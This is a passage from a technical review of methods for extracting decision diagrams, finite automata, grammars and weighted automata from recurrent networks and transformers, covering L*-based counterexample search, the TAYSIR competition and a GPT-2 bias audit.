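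In one example, a module predicts when a taxiing aircraft can rely on its camera. A diagram that agreed with the module on 94% of samples scored 0.71 for readability. Another agreed on 90% and scored 0.89. Its rule is that the camera can be trusted in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. A third diagram scored 0.95 but agreed on only 61%. With a method that returns a single diagram, the user would not have seen these options. The module in this example was a decision tree, but the other two models tested were networks with three and five hidden layers of 200 units. Finding one diagram usually took less than 20 seconds, though the slowest took 22 minutes.

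The statistical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the diagram's accuracy is within five percentage points of that of the best diagram of the permitted size. If the best one matches the network poorly, so will the result. The sample sizes also depend on the assumption that some permitted diagram matches the model perfectly. If that held for the aircraft module, some diagram would match every sample, but the one that Torfah and colleagues recommend to users who care only about accuracy matches 94%. By their formula, dropping the assumption would raise the number of samples from 333 to about 14,000, and the solver's problem would grow in proportion.

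*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) makes the search faster by accepting a weaker guarantee. A randomised search proposes decision trees, and a SAT solver then looks for a slightly better tree near each one. If the solver finds one, the new tree replaces the original and the check repeats. This has the form of a counterexample loop in which the counterexample is a better tree rather than an input. On the aircraft module, the solver found an equally readable tree that raised agreement from 91.6% to 91.8%.

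On two datasets where the 2021 tool found nothing in 20 minutes, the new tool returned at least four trees each and proved two of them locally optimal. The networks were tiny, with four hidden layers of seven units. The guarantee on agreement was also loose. It allowed the measured figure to be off by 25 percentage points, so a tree measured at 92% could actually agree with the network on as few as 67% of inputs.

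### Checking a tree one leaf at a time

The SAT solver in this work proves that a tree is hard to improve on the samples, but not that it agrees with the network on other inputs. Small trees are well suited to checking this agreement. If every test compares one feature with a threshold, each leaf covers a box of inputs and gives them all the same answer. The tree matches the network exactly if the network gives each leaf's answer throughout that leaf's box. A tree with 15 yes/no tests has 16 leaves, so the check takes 16 queries, each in a form that neural network verifiers already accept. If a verifier finds a counterexample, the tree learner could split the leaf there and try again. Verifiers have already answered very similar queries in the taxiing benchmark, where each region has a linear formula instead of a fixed answer.

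A check like this could also extend a safety proof from the program to the network. Zhu and colleagues' invariants can allow for bounded disturbances, such as a bend in the road. If a verifier proved that the network's force never differs from the program's by more than some margin inside the invariant, and the safety proof still held with a disturbance of that size, the proof would cover the network without a shield. This can work only if the network is safe, and in 8 of the 15 tasks the simulations had already shown that it was not.

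## How are finite automata extracted from recurrent networks?

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time, as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) does, and has no fixed list of features for a decision tree to test. Automata are therefore the natural language for programs that explain these networks. The main methods for extracting automata also search for counterexamples, unlike most of the tree methods.

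### Cutting the hidden states into cells

The earliest methods had no counterexample loop. They grouped similar hidden states together and treated each group as one state of an automaton. Giles and colleagues began doing this in the early 1990s, and Omlin and Giles published a well-known version in 1996. It divides the range of each number in the hidden state into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into cells. It then explores the cells:

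1. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state.
2. Feed the network each symbol of the alphabet and record which cell it moves to.
3. Repeat this from every new cell. The first hidden state found in a cell stands for the whole cell and decides whether it accepts.

The choice of q can change the result completely. Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to 1 with every symbol, giving 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The network accepts a string when the final number is above 0.8, so it accepts every string of three or more symbols.

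| Intervals (q) | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|
| 2 | two states, rejects everything |
| 4 | three states, rejects everything |
| 8 | four states, accepts strings of three or more symbols |
| 16 | five states, accepts strings of three or more symbols |

With four intervals, 0.75 and 0.875 fall in the same cell. The method reaches 0.75 first, and the network rejects there, so the method marks the whole cell as rejecting.

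The network is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from how its states are divided. In 1994, John Kolen objected that an extracted machine can be an artefact of how the observer divides those states, and so may not describe anything in the network.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites a result that partly answers the objection. Casey proved in 1996 that a network that robustly learns a regular language (one that some finite automaton recognises) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that automaton. But an investigator usually doesn't know whether a trained network has robustly learned such a language, and extraction with a badly chosen q can still miss the automaton.

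The basic procedure in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats two strings as leading to the same automaton state when they produce the same hidden state in the network, so it doesn't need to divide the hidden states into regions. The network computes each new hidden state from only the previous one and the next symbol, so adding the same symbols to both strings will again produce matching hidden states.

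Cutting also becomes impractical as networks grow. With only two intervals per number, a hidden state of 50 numbers has 2⁵⁰ cells, about 10¹⁵. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with eight hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran that method for 1,000 seconds on each of a set of larger networks, and it did not finish on any of them. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and gave no answer on nearly all strings of 1,000 symbols.

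### Learning an automaton with L*

Angluin's L* algorithm builds an automaton from membership and equivalence queries, the two kinds of query that Shih, Darwiche and Choi used to learn diagrams. Here an equivalence query checks a proposed automaton, called a hypothesis.

Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s and accepts those in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three, including zero. L* uses an observation table to record whether the network accepts each string it tests. It starts with the empty string, then tests each symbol after it. The network accepts the empty string but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state, and L* also tests 1 followed by each symbol.

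| Beginning | Network's answer | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | A |
| 1 | reject | B |
| 10 | reject | B |
| 11 | reject | B |

Every symbol now leads from each known state to a known state, so L* can construct a hypothesis automaton. In state A, a 0 leads back to A and a 1 leads to B. In state B, both symbols lead back to B. This two-state automaton accepts exactly the strings with no 1s.

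The equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. In the hypothesis, 1 and 11 lead to the same state, so adding a 1 to either should give the same answer. But the network rejects 11 and accepts 111. The ending 1 therefore distinguishes 1 from 11, and L* adds a column for it. The row for 11 no longer matches any other, so 11 becomes a third state, and L* then tests 11 followed by each symbol.

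| Beginning | Network's answer | Answer with 1 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | A |
| 0 | accept | reject | A |
| 1 | reject | reject | B |
| 10 | reject | reject | B |
| 11 | reject | accept | C |
| 110 | reject | accept | C |
| 111 | accept | reject | A |

In the new automaton, each 1 moves the state from A to B, from B to C or from C back to A, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. This is correct. The three states track the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three. L* used one counterexample and ran the network on 11 different strings to find them.

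L* finds the smallest automaton that matches the network, provided that one exists and every query gets a correct answer. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest matching automaton. If that automaton has n states, L* therefore makes at most n equivalence queries.

Equivalence queries are the difficult part, since a proof is out of reach for large recurrent networks and random strings may miss rare disagreements.

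### Using the hidden states to find counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries with a search guided by the network's hidden states. They divide these states into cells, as Omlin and Giles did, but they start with a single cell and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. The search feeds the same strings to the network and the hypothesis and keeps track of which cell and which state of the hypothesis each string leads to. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

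- **The answers differ.** The network accepts a string that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. That string is a counterexample, and L* revises the hypothesis.
- **One cell matches two states.** Two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis has no redundant states, so some ending must make it give different answers after the two strings. The search adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the hypothesis on either, the search has found a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the network does treat the two strings differently, so the cell is too coarse and the search splits it.

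The wrong two-state hypothesis from the previous example shows both. At first there is only one cell, which contains both the empty string and the string 1, but the hypothesis is in state A after the empty string and in state B after 1. The network and the hypothesis both accept the empty string and reject 1, so the search splits the cell and starts again. Suppose that 11 now falls in the same cell as the empty string. This is another conflict, because the hypothesis is in state B after 11. The network and the hypothesis both reject 11, so the search splits the cell again. The string 11 now has its own cell, and the search continues to 111, where it finds the counterexample.

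If 11 had instead fallen in the same cell as 1, the search would have found no conflict, because the hypothesis is in B after both. The search doesn't explore a cell twice, so it would never have reached 111 and would have accepted the wrong automaton.

To keep the extraction from stopping too early, Weiss and colleagues supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and they make the first split much finer than the later ones. In their experiments, the first split cut the space along the ten numbers that differed most, which can create up to 1,024 cells. Each later split adds only one cell. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws a curved boundary around one hidden state with as much room as possible on either side.

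The method guarantees that every counterexample is real, because the search checks each one against the network. Every state of the final automaton is also justified by actual inputs, since L* creates a state only when the network's outputs require one. This is a good reply to Kolen. The cells only guide the search, so a bad division into cells can make the method miss a state but can't make it add a false one.

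However, the method does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. The search stops when it finds no more conflicts between the hypothesis and the cells, but both can misrepresent the network in the same way. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. Judging from the averages reported for the group of three networks that included this one, the automaton agreed with the network on only about 80% of strings.

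### How well the automata match

Most experiments used GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state retains. Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1, such as "no three 0s in a row". The method recovered the correct automaton, the largest of which has five states, from each network in under two seconds.

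They then trained 54 networks on random languages whose automata have five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method produced exactly the automaton for the language the network was trained on. Most of the other automata were very close to their networks. In 16 of the 18 groups of three networks, average agreement was above 99.7% at every string length tested, including 1,000.

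The largest of these networks have two layers of 500 units each, or roughly two to three million weights. These networks often gave automata with only five or ten states, which seems to support the earlier point that the synthesiser's work depends on the function and not on the network's size.

Some automata were much bigger than expected. One network trained on a five-state language gave an automaton with 150 states before time ran out, and the other two networks in its group gave automata with 93 and 5 states. Each extra state reflects the network's actual behavior, but a reader might learn more from the language's five-state automaton and a list of the network's exceptions to it.

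The search also beat random sampling on a harder language, strings over 28 symbols in which the parentheses balance. Both versions used L* and had a 400-second time limit. The table shows how well each automaton agrees with the network on the network's training strings and the deepest nesting the automaton handles correctly.

| Network | Agreement, search by cells | Agreement, random strings | Depth, search by cells | Depth, random strings |
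|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random sampling is bad at finding counterexamples here because nested parentheses almost never occur by chance. A random six-symbol string is "((()))" about once in 480 million draws. The guided search found that string in about two seconds for the GRU. With each such counterexample, L* learned one more level of nesting.

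No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because each extra level requires more states. The loop would therefore never have ended if the GRU had been perfect. After several levels, however, the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. Random sampling found no such string.

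### Why some extractions never finish

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It found seven counterexamples in 400 seconds. Three were mistakes by the network ("25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net"), and the other four were mistakes in the hypothesis. Random sampling found no counterexamples in the same time.

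The extraction failed. After 178 seconds, L* had proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L* then ran out of time during the next revision.

This happens because L* does not tolerate noise. If a network has learned a simple rule with scattered exceptions, the automaton has to reproduce every exception, because each is part of the network's behavior. Each exception can add states, and each state needs a transition for every symbol. The email alphabet has 38 symbols, so 134 states need more than 5,000 transitions, and a new ending in the table requires an answer for every transition. The exceptions may also have no pattern that a small automaton can express.

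Extraction can reveal errors that accuracy tests miss. Another network was trained to recognize strings with one or more 1s, then 2s, and so on up to 5s, with letters scattered among them. It scored 100% on its training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the automaton for this language. The search continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network also accepts "aca11", which contains no 2s, 3s, 4s or 5s. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string and more than 99.9% of random ones.

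A failed extraction can still be useful to an overseer. It produces short, concrete examples of mistakes that the test set missed, and an automaton that keeps growing suggests that the network has learned something more complicated than the intended rule. Weiss and colleagues found such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores. But someone has to know the intended rule to tell which counterexamples are the network's mistakes.

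### Checking one requirement instead of everything

An overseer may only need to know whether a network ever breaks a particular rule. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) write the rule as a second automaton. For a network that checks XML documents, the rule might be that every opening tag has a closing tag somewhere after it. The network breaks the rule if it accepts a string that the rule forbids.

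L* produces hypotheses as before, but the investigator first compares each one with the rule. Comparing two automata is exact and fast. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden string, the investigator runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the network violates the rule and the search stops. Otherwise the string is a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis obeys the rule, the investigator samples random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

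Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this with random testing alone and with extracting a full automaton before checking it. They trained 30 LSTMs on random languages and tested them against 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of violating string | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,000 |
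| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3.7 million |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,000 |

Random testing found slightly more violations, but a forbidden string of 111 symbols is hard to learn from. Checking during extraction also produced much smaller automata than extracting first and checking afterwards, with an average of 26 states instead of 319. They can be smaller because extraction stops as soon as the check has a result, so they may describe the rest of the network's behaviour poorly.

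The automaton can also show that a violation belongs to a pattern, which tells an overseer more than a single bad input does. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the part "abce" was a loop in the extracted automaton. The team repeated that part up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found loops like this in 81 of the 109 violations.

In a more realistic test, seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact between people in places such as schools and hospitals, which could help trace infections. For all seven, a two-state automaton was enough to find a violation, in which the network treated two people as having met when they never had. This took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 11 minutes when an automaton was extracted before checking for violations.

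### The 2023 TAYSIR competition

Most of these tests come from the people who designed the methods. In the TAYSIR competition, every team received the same trained networks and had to produce simpler models that behave like them (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. One track scored teams on 11 networks that accept or reject strings.

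*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning approach. The team used L* and a related algorithm, and looked for counterexamples by testing the network without examining its hidden states. The table gives the organisers' figures for disagreement on hidden test strings. For tasks 9 to 11, the number of states is approximate because the team stopped learning after a set number of rounds.

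| Task | What the network learned from | States in the automaton | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artificial regular language | 7,708 | 7.5% |
| 2–5 | artificial regular languages | 5 to 9 | 0% |
| 6 | artificial regular language | 18 | 0.002% |
| 7 | artificial regular language (a small transformer) | 2 | 0% |
| 8 | proteins, enzyme or not | no useful automaton | 32.7% |
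| 9 | artificial language with nesting | 200 | 0.7% |
| 10 | artificial language with nesting | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 11 | proteins, enzyme or not | 500 | 0.8% |

Six of the eleven networks behave almost exactly like automata small enough to draw on a page. The other five require automata with hundreds or thousands of states, or the method fails on them completely. On task 8, three of the four listed entries had the same error rate, probably the rate a program would get by always giving the same answer.

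The results for tasks 9 to 11 look better than they are. Judging by other entries' scores, a program that always gives the same answer would disagree with the network on only about 7% of strings in tasks 9 and 10, and on 29% in task 11. The automata disagree with the networks much less often than that, but the networks themselves were right only 60% to 65% of the time, so the automaton for task 11 accurately reproduces a network that had barely learned to recognise enzymes.

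An automaton could be incomplete even when it rarely disagreed with the network on test strings. The 18-state automaton for task 6 was wrong on about one test string in 50,000. When Muškardin and colleagues used stronger testing, they found many counterexamples, and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language imperfectly, much like the email classifier.

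The runners-up, Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, also learned automata from queries, but checked equivalence using random samples with a PAC guarantee. They matched the winners on the easy tasks but had two to four times as much disagreement on tasks 9 to 11. The difference may reflect the quality of the counterexamples, although the teams' methods differed in other ways.

The organisers' baseline clustered hidden states, as in the early 1990s, and did about as well as guessing on tasks 1 to 6. That comparison is unfair to clustering because the organisers had excluded the networks on which the baseline worked well.

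Half of each score measured disagreement with the network, and the other half measured memory and computing time. Memory and computing time are poor measures of how easily a person can understand a model. An automaton with 7,708 states runs quickly and uses little memory, but it is too large for anyone to read.

### Recent work on recurrent networks

Several later methods change how the states are found. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) builds automata by merging states and obtains faithful ones for all seven Tomita grammars. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to networks whose inputs are lists of numbers, which amounts to an infinite alphabet. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the network's design and training to make extraction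 easier, so it doesn't apply to existing networks.

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep Weiss and colleagues' loop but simplify the splitting. To put two hidden states in different cells, they cut halfway between the states, at a right angle to the line joining them. For the states (0, 0) and (2, 0), the cut is the line where the first coordinate equals 1. This takes one short calculation, and in their tests it was significantly faster than fitting curved boundaries.

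They trained an LSTM and a GRU on each of 27 small languages and allowed ten seconds per extraction. Their networks were tiny, with 16 hidden units. They compared each automaton with its network on all strings of up to 15 symbols, or up to 10 for languages with three-symbol alphabets. The automata matched 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs on every string, to the precision reported.

The matches include networks that had learned the wrong rule. In one case, the language consisted of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The LSTM classified only 83% of strings correctly, and half the strings it accepted were not in the language. A four-state automaton reproduced all of its answers. A network that accepts every string of even length would get exactly these scores, so this one probably learned something close to that rule. Someone reading the automaton would see such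 a mistake at once, but from the accuracy alone they would know only that something is wrong.

The worst failure was on the language "the fifth symbol from the end is 1". The LSTM had learned it with 99% accuracy, but the extracted automaton had 28 states and agreed with the network on only 68% of strings. Any automaton for this language must remember the last five symbols, which takes 32 states, and the search was still finding problems when its ten seconds ran out. In Python, the same rule is just `s[-5] == "1"` for any string of at least five symbols. An extraction can therefore time out even when the network has generalised, if the program language has no short way to express the rule.

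## Do automaton methods work on transformers and nested languages?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next. At each position, it uses attention to recompute its answer from all the earlier tokens.

L* needs only a network's outputs, so it runs on transformers unchanged. But the guided counterexample search of Weiss and colleagues (2018) needs hidden states that it can divide into cells. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) instead used the activations just before the output layer. These determine the network's output almost directly, as a hidden state does. Zhang, Wei and Sun had trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene consider this step unnecessary and object that the automaton's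 states correspond to those of the recurrent network.

These final activations are an imperfect substitute because later positions never use them. Two strings can therefore have identical final activations and still behave differently when the same symbols follow. The search explores each cell from only one string, so it could miss such differences.

### Seven small languages

A Moore machine is a finite automaton in which each state has an output from a fixed set of labels, which may include more than "accept" and "reject". This suits transformers that learn other tasks, such as predicting which symbols may come next. For strings that repeat "01", a Moore machine for this task has three states:

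| State | What may come next |
|---|---|
| At the start or after a complete "01" | 0, or the end of the string |
| After a 0 that still needs its 1 | 1 |
| After any mistake | nothing |

The last one is a garbage state, which no continuation can leave.

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers of width 16 to predict the automaton's state after each symbol. For each language, they trained three networks on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. The last two columns compare the extracted machine with the network and give averages over the three runs.

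| Language | Correct machine extracted | Agreement on the last ten positions | Average length before the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 3 of 3 | 100% | none found |
| Position on a row of two squares | 3 of 3 | 100% | none found |
| Position on a row of three squares | 3 of 3 | 95% | 77 |
| Repeats of "01" | 3 of 3 | 99.6% | 88 |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 3 of 3 | 100% | 45 |
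| Starts with 1 | 2 of 3 | 65% | 60 |
| Odd number of 1s (parity) | 2 of 3 | 50% | 18 |

The method recovered the correct machine from all three networks on five languages, usually in about 0.2 seconds. But the correct machine for the language does not always match the network. For nested brackets, the two first disagreed after 45 symbols on average. They agreed perfectly at the end of the strings, but this was probably easy, because nearly every test string had broken the rule by then and both only had to output the garbage state.

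The results for parity are worse. None of the networks learned it well enough to handle long strings, yet two of the three extractions ended within a quarter of a second with a perfect parity machine. Late in the test strings, the extracted machines agreed with the networks only about half the time. A reader of the parity machine would wrongly conclude that the network computes parity. A few random strings of 100 symbols would almost certainly have exposed the disagreement, but the search stopped before reaching strings that long.

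Extraction was more informative for networks trained only on valid strings. With no examples of broken rules, these networks did not learn the garbage state. For the rule "only 1s", the extracted machine treats every string as valid, and it agreed with the network at every position tested.

Sequence accuracy, a common measure, can miss this mistake. It counts a string as accepted if the network marks every symbol in it as allowed and then allows the string to end. Suppose a network that has learned repeats of "01" receives a string starting with 1. It correctly marks the 1 as forbidden, but then predicts that a 0 may follow, as if the 1 had been allowed. The string is already rejected, so the wrong prediction doesn't affect the score, and the network can score 100% without having learned the right machine.

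### Why brackets need a different program language

A finite automaton can't check arbitrarily deep bracket nesting because it has too few states to distinguish every depth. Suppose an automaton has n states and reads strings of 0 to n opening brackets. There are n + 1 strings, so at least two must lead to the same state. If those two have three and five brackets, the automaton gives the same answer for both after three closing brackets are added, although only the first string is then balanced.

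Limiting the nesting depth makes a finite automaton possible, but it can be large. The automaton needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket and a depth limit of ten, there are 2,047 such sequences.

A grammar avoids this because its rules can refer to themselves. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) found the pattern by which the automata that L* extracts from a recurrent network grow, and converted that pattern into a grammar. They note that the networks become less accurate as nesting deepens, so the grammar can help classify strings. The grammar is then more accurate than the network, but it describes the network's behavior less faithfully.

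A visibly pushdown grammar divides symbols into opening, closing and ordinary ones, and its rules introduce an opening symbol only together with its matching closing symbol. Balanced parentheses need just two rules. A balanced string is either empty or consists of an opening parenthesis, a balanced string, a closing parenthesis and another balanced string, in that order. Arithmetic expressions and much of programming language syntax have this kind of nesting.

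### Strings that no grammar could accept

Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, learn these grammars from a network's yes/no answers alone. They build on a method by Barbot and colleagues (2021) that doesn't work on transformers because it searches a recurrent network's hidden states for counterexamples. They instead look for counterexamples by comparing the network with the current hypothesis on random samples, with a PAC guarantee.

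The samples are trees, because a tree shows which brackets belong together. Each opening bracket has two branches, one for its contents and one for its closing bracket followed by the rest of the string. A version of L* then learns an automaton that reads trees, and a final step turns the automaton into a grammar.

Some trees are malformed, such as one whose symbols, read in order, give "(()", which has an unclosed bracket. The 2021 method counts every malformed tree as rejected without running the network. This is harmless if the network accepts only balanced strings, so da Silva and Yovine tested whether it does. They use the term "leakage witness" for an unbalanced string that the network accepts. A single witness proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with those brackets can fully describe the network.

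One study compared two learners on a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The restricted learner automatically rejects unbalanced strings, while the other uses the network's answers on them.

| | Restricted learner | Fuller learner |
|---|---|---|
| States in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| Queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Tests on unbalanced strings | 78 | 12,001 |
| Tests in which the network accepted | 33 | 9,535 |

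The network accepted the unbalanced string in 79% of the fuller learner's tests, including strings with too many opening brackets and strings with too many closing ones. The restricted learner still returned exactly the right two-rule grammar, which wrongly suggests that the network checks brackets perfectly.

The choice of program language hid this behaviour. A visibly pushdown grammar accepts only balanced strings, so it could not have represented the mistake. A poor program language usually leads to low agreement, as when a shallow decision tree is used to compute parity. Here agreement looked perfect because the learner replaced the network's answers on unbalanced strings with "reject". The restricted learner's PAC guarantee applies to the answers after this replacement, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

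The 53-state count is not a good measure of the network's complexity. On an artificial target that accepts every string, the fuller learner built 21 states, although an ordinary automaton needs only one. The witnesses are more useful to an overseer. Another artificial target accepted balanced strings with or without an extra closing bracket in front. All 1,777 witnesses had too many closing brackets, which points to the flaw.

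Finding no witnesses is weaker evidence, because the learner tests only the unbalanced strings that happen to come up.

### Automata that output numbers

Language models output probabilities, which an accept/reject automaton can't express. A weighted automaton keeps a list of numbers, one per state. Each symbol multiplies the list by a matrix, and a final set of weights turns the result into a single number:

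f(w) = α · A(w₁) · A(w₂) ⋯ A(wₙ) · β

Here α is the starting list, A(wᵢ) is the matrix for the i-th symbol, and β holds the final weights. A two-state automaton of this kind can count the 1s in a string of any length. It starts with the list (1, 0). Each 1 in the string adds the first number in the list to the second, and each 0 changes nothing. The output is the second number.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, used a counterexample loop to extract weighted automata from recurrent networks. They fitted a function that predicts the automaton's state, a list of numbers, from the network's hidden state, and used it to decide which strings to test first. The automata ran about 1,300 times as fast as the networks, but on a weighted version of balanced brackets, the automata matched the network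 only up to a limited nesting depth.

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a simpler machine in which each state gives a probability for every possible next symbol. A network's probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so plain L* would keep adding states. Their version of L* treats two sets of probabilities as equal if no probability differs by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1.

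The method recovered the right structure from recurrent networks trained on small automata with up to nine states, but it did much worse on more realistic data. On a language with 60 symbols, the automaton reached its limit of 5,000 states, and its most likely next symbol still differed from the network's 59% of the time. A table built from five million sampled strings, which predicts each symbol from the previous four, differed only 29% of the time. Weiss and colleagues note that their algorithm also runs on transformers, but that the analogy between the network's states and the automaton's then no longer holds.

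### A reduction from transformers, on paper

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to restore the analogy by turning a transformer into a recurrent network first. Attention computes a weighted average of values:

h = Σ vᵢ·exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

A recurrent network can read the tokens in order and keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of this fraction. However, q comes from the last token, so the network would need that token before reading the first. It could instead keep a separate pair of totals for every token in the vocabulary. This works because their transformer has a single layer and no information about position. For the same reason, shuffling all but the last token never changes its output, which is a serious limitation for a language model.

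The second step builds a table instead of running a counterexample loop. The table has a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending up to a chosen length, and each cell holds the network's output on the combined string. If the table is a combination of r patterns, a weighted automaton with r states can reproduce it. Otherwise, the method keeps only the r strongest patterns, which introduces some error.

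The table is too large for this to be practical. It has about four million cells for two symbols and lengths up to ten, but more than 6 × 10¹⁸ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and lengths up to two. Agarwal and colleagues say that such obstacles kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

### Checking extracted states against known ones

Even if an automaton's states fit a transformer's activations, the transformer may not have learned those states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on data with known states. A random process moved between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and emitted one of six symbols at each step. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the symbols.

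The analysis grouped the transformers' final activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and measured how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. It had no counterexample loop. The table shows how far the measured transition probabilities were from the true ones, averaged over five training runs.

| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
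|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the first row, activations follow the states even in the untrained control, so the match is not evidence of anything the transformer learned. This happens because the symbols reveal the state clearly, and even a network with random weights has activations that reflect recent symbols. Only the middle row shows a clear effect of training.

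The last row is harder to interpret because a transformer could meet the training target without learning anything about the hidden states. Training stopped once a transformer's prediction error was within 0.02 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible. But the published probabilities imply that, in this condition, knowing the hidden state improves predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the average symbol frequencies. The failure to find the states may therefore mean that the transformer had not learned them.

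A causal test swapped activations between sequences. In the clearest condition, swaps within a cluster barely changed the prediction (0.009), while swaps between clusters changed it much more (0.236). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar final activations would lead to similar predictions anyway. Later positions also never read those activations, so the swap can't show that the transformer carries a state forward.

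### Large vocabularies and real language models

L* needs at least one query for every symbol in every state, so learning an automaton with 100 states over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes at least five million queries. Deeper nesting adds states and therefore requires more queries.

Lattice automata reduce the number of transitions by labelling each one with a range of inputs instead of a single symbol. Slimi and colleagues used them for recurrent networks that read sequences of numbers. In one language, for example, strings cannot contain three negative numbers in a row, and a single transition can cover all numbers from −10 up to 0. The method records the network's hidden states on sample sequences and merges automaton states whose hidden states are similar, without searching for counterexamples. The automata had one to four states and matched the networks on every test for all seven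 number languages.

However, the user has to divide the inputs into classes first. In these tests, the languages themselves depended on simple ranges such as negative and positive numbers, but nobody knows in advance which tokens a language model treats alike. If the classes are too coarse, the method may find two sequences that the automaton cannot distinguish but the network classifies differently, and the user then has to try a finer division.

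The result closest to a real language model is on GPT-2, released in 2019. In *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) used an automaton to restrict what GPT-2 could write, which avoided its large vocabulary. They then learned a second automaton from queries to the restricted model, and looked for counterexamples by sampling strings from each candidate automaton.

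In one experiment, researchers restricted GPT-2 to digits, so it generated decimals between 0 and 1. They spent at most 30 seconds learning an automaton from it, then sampled 10,000 numbers from each. Statistical tests found no difference between the two samples. When the researchers allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens and up to five minutes of learning, the first digits still matched, but finer comparisons showed clear differences.

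They also tested GPT-2 for gender bias by having it complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, keeping only the two most likely. The answers depended on whether the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was set to put a space before each word.

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| With the space | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | medicine 65%, business 35% |
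| Without the space | art 72%, math 28% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included and only for the woman when it is omitted. Two auditors who tried different settings could therefore draw opposite conclusions, even if both automata matched the restricted model exactly.

None of these methods has produced an automaton for a language model generating text without constraints. Carrasco and colleagues describe GPT-2 only under the constraints they imposed, and the other transformers in these experiments were small networks trained on artificial languages.

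## How can Python code be read off a recurrent network's states?

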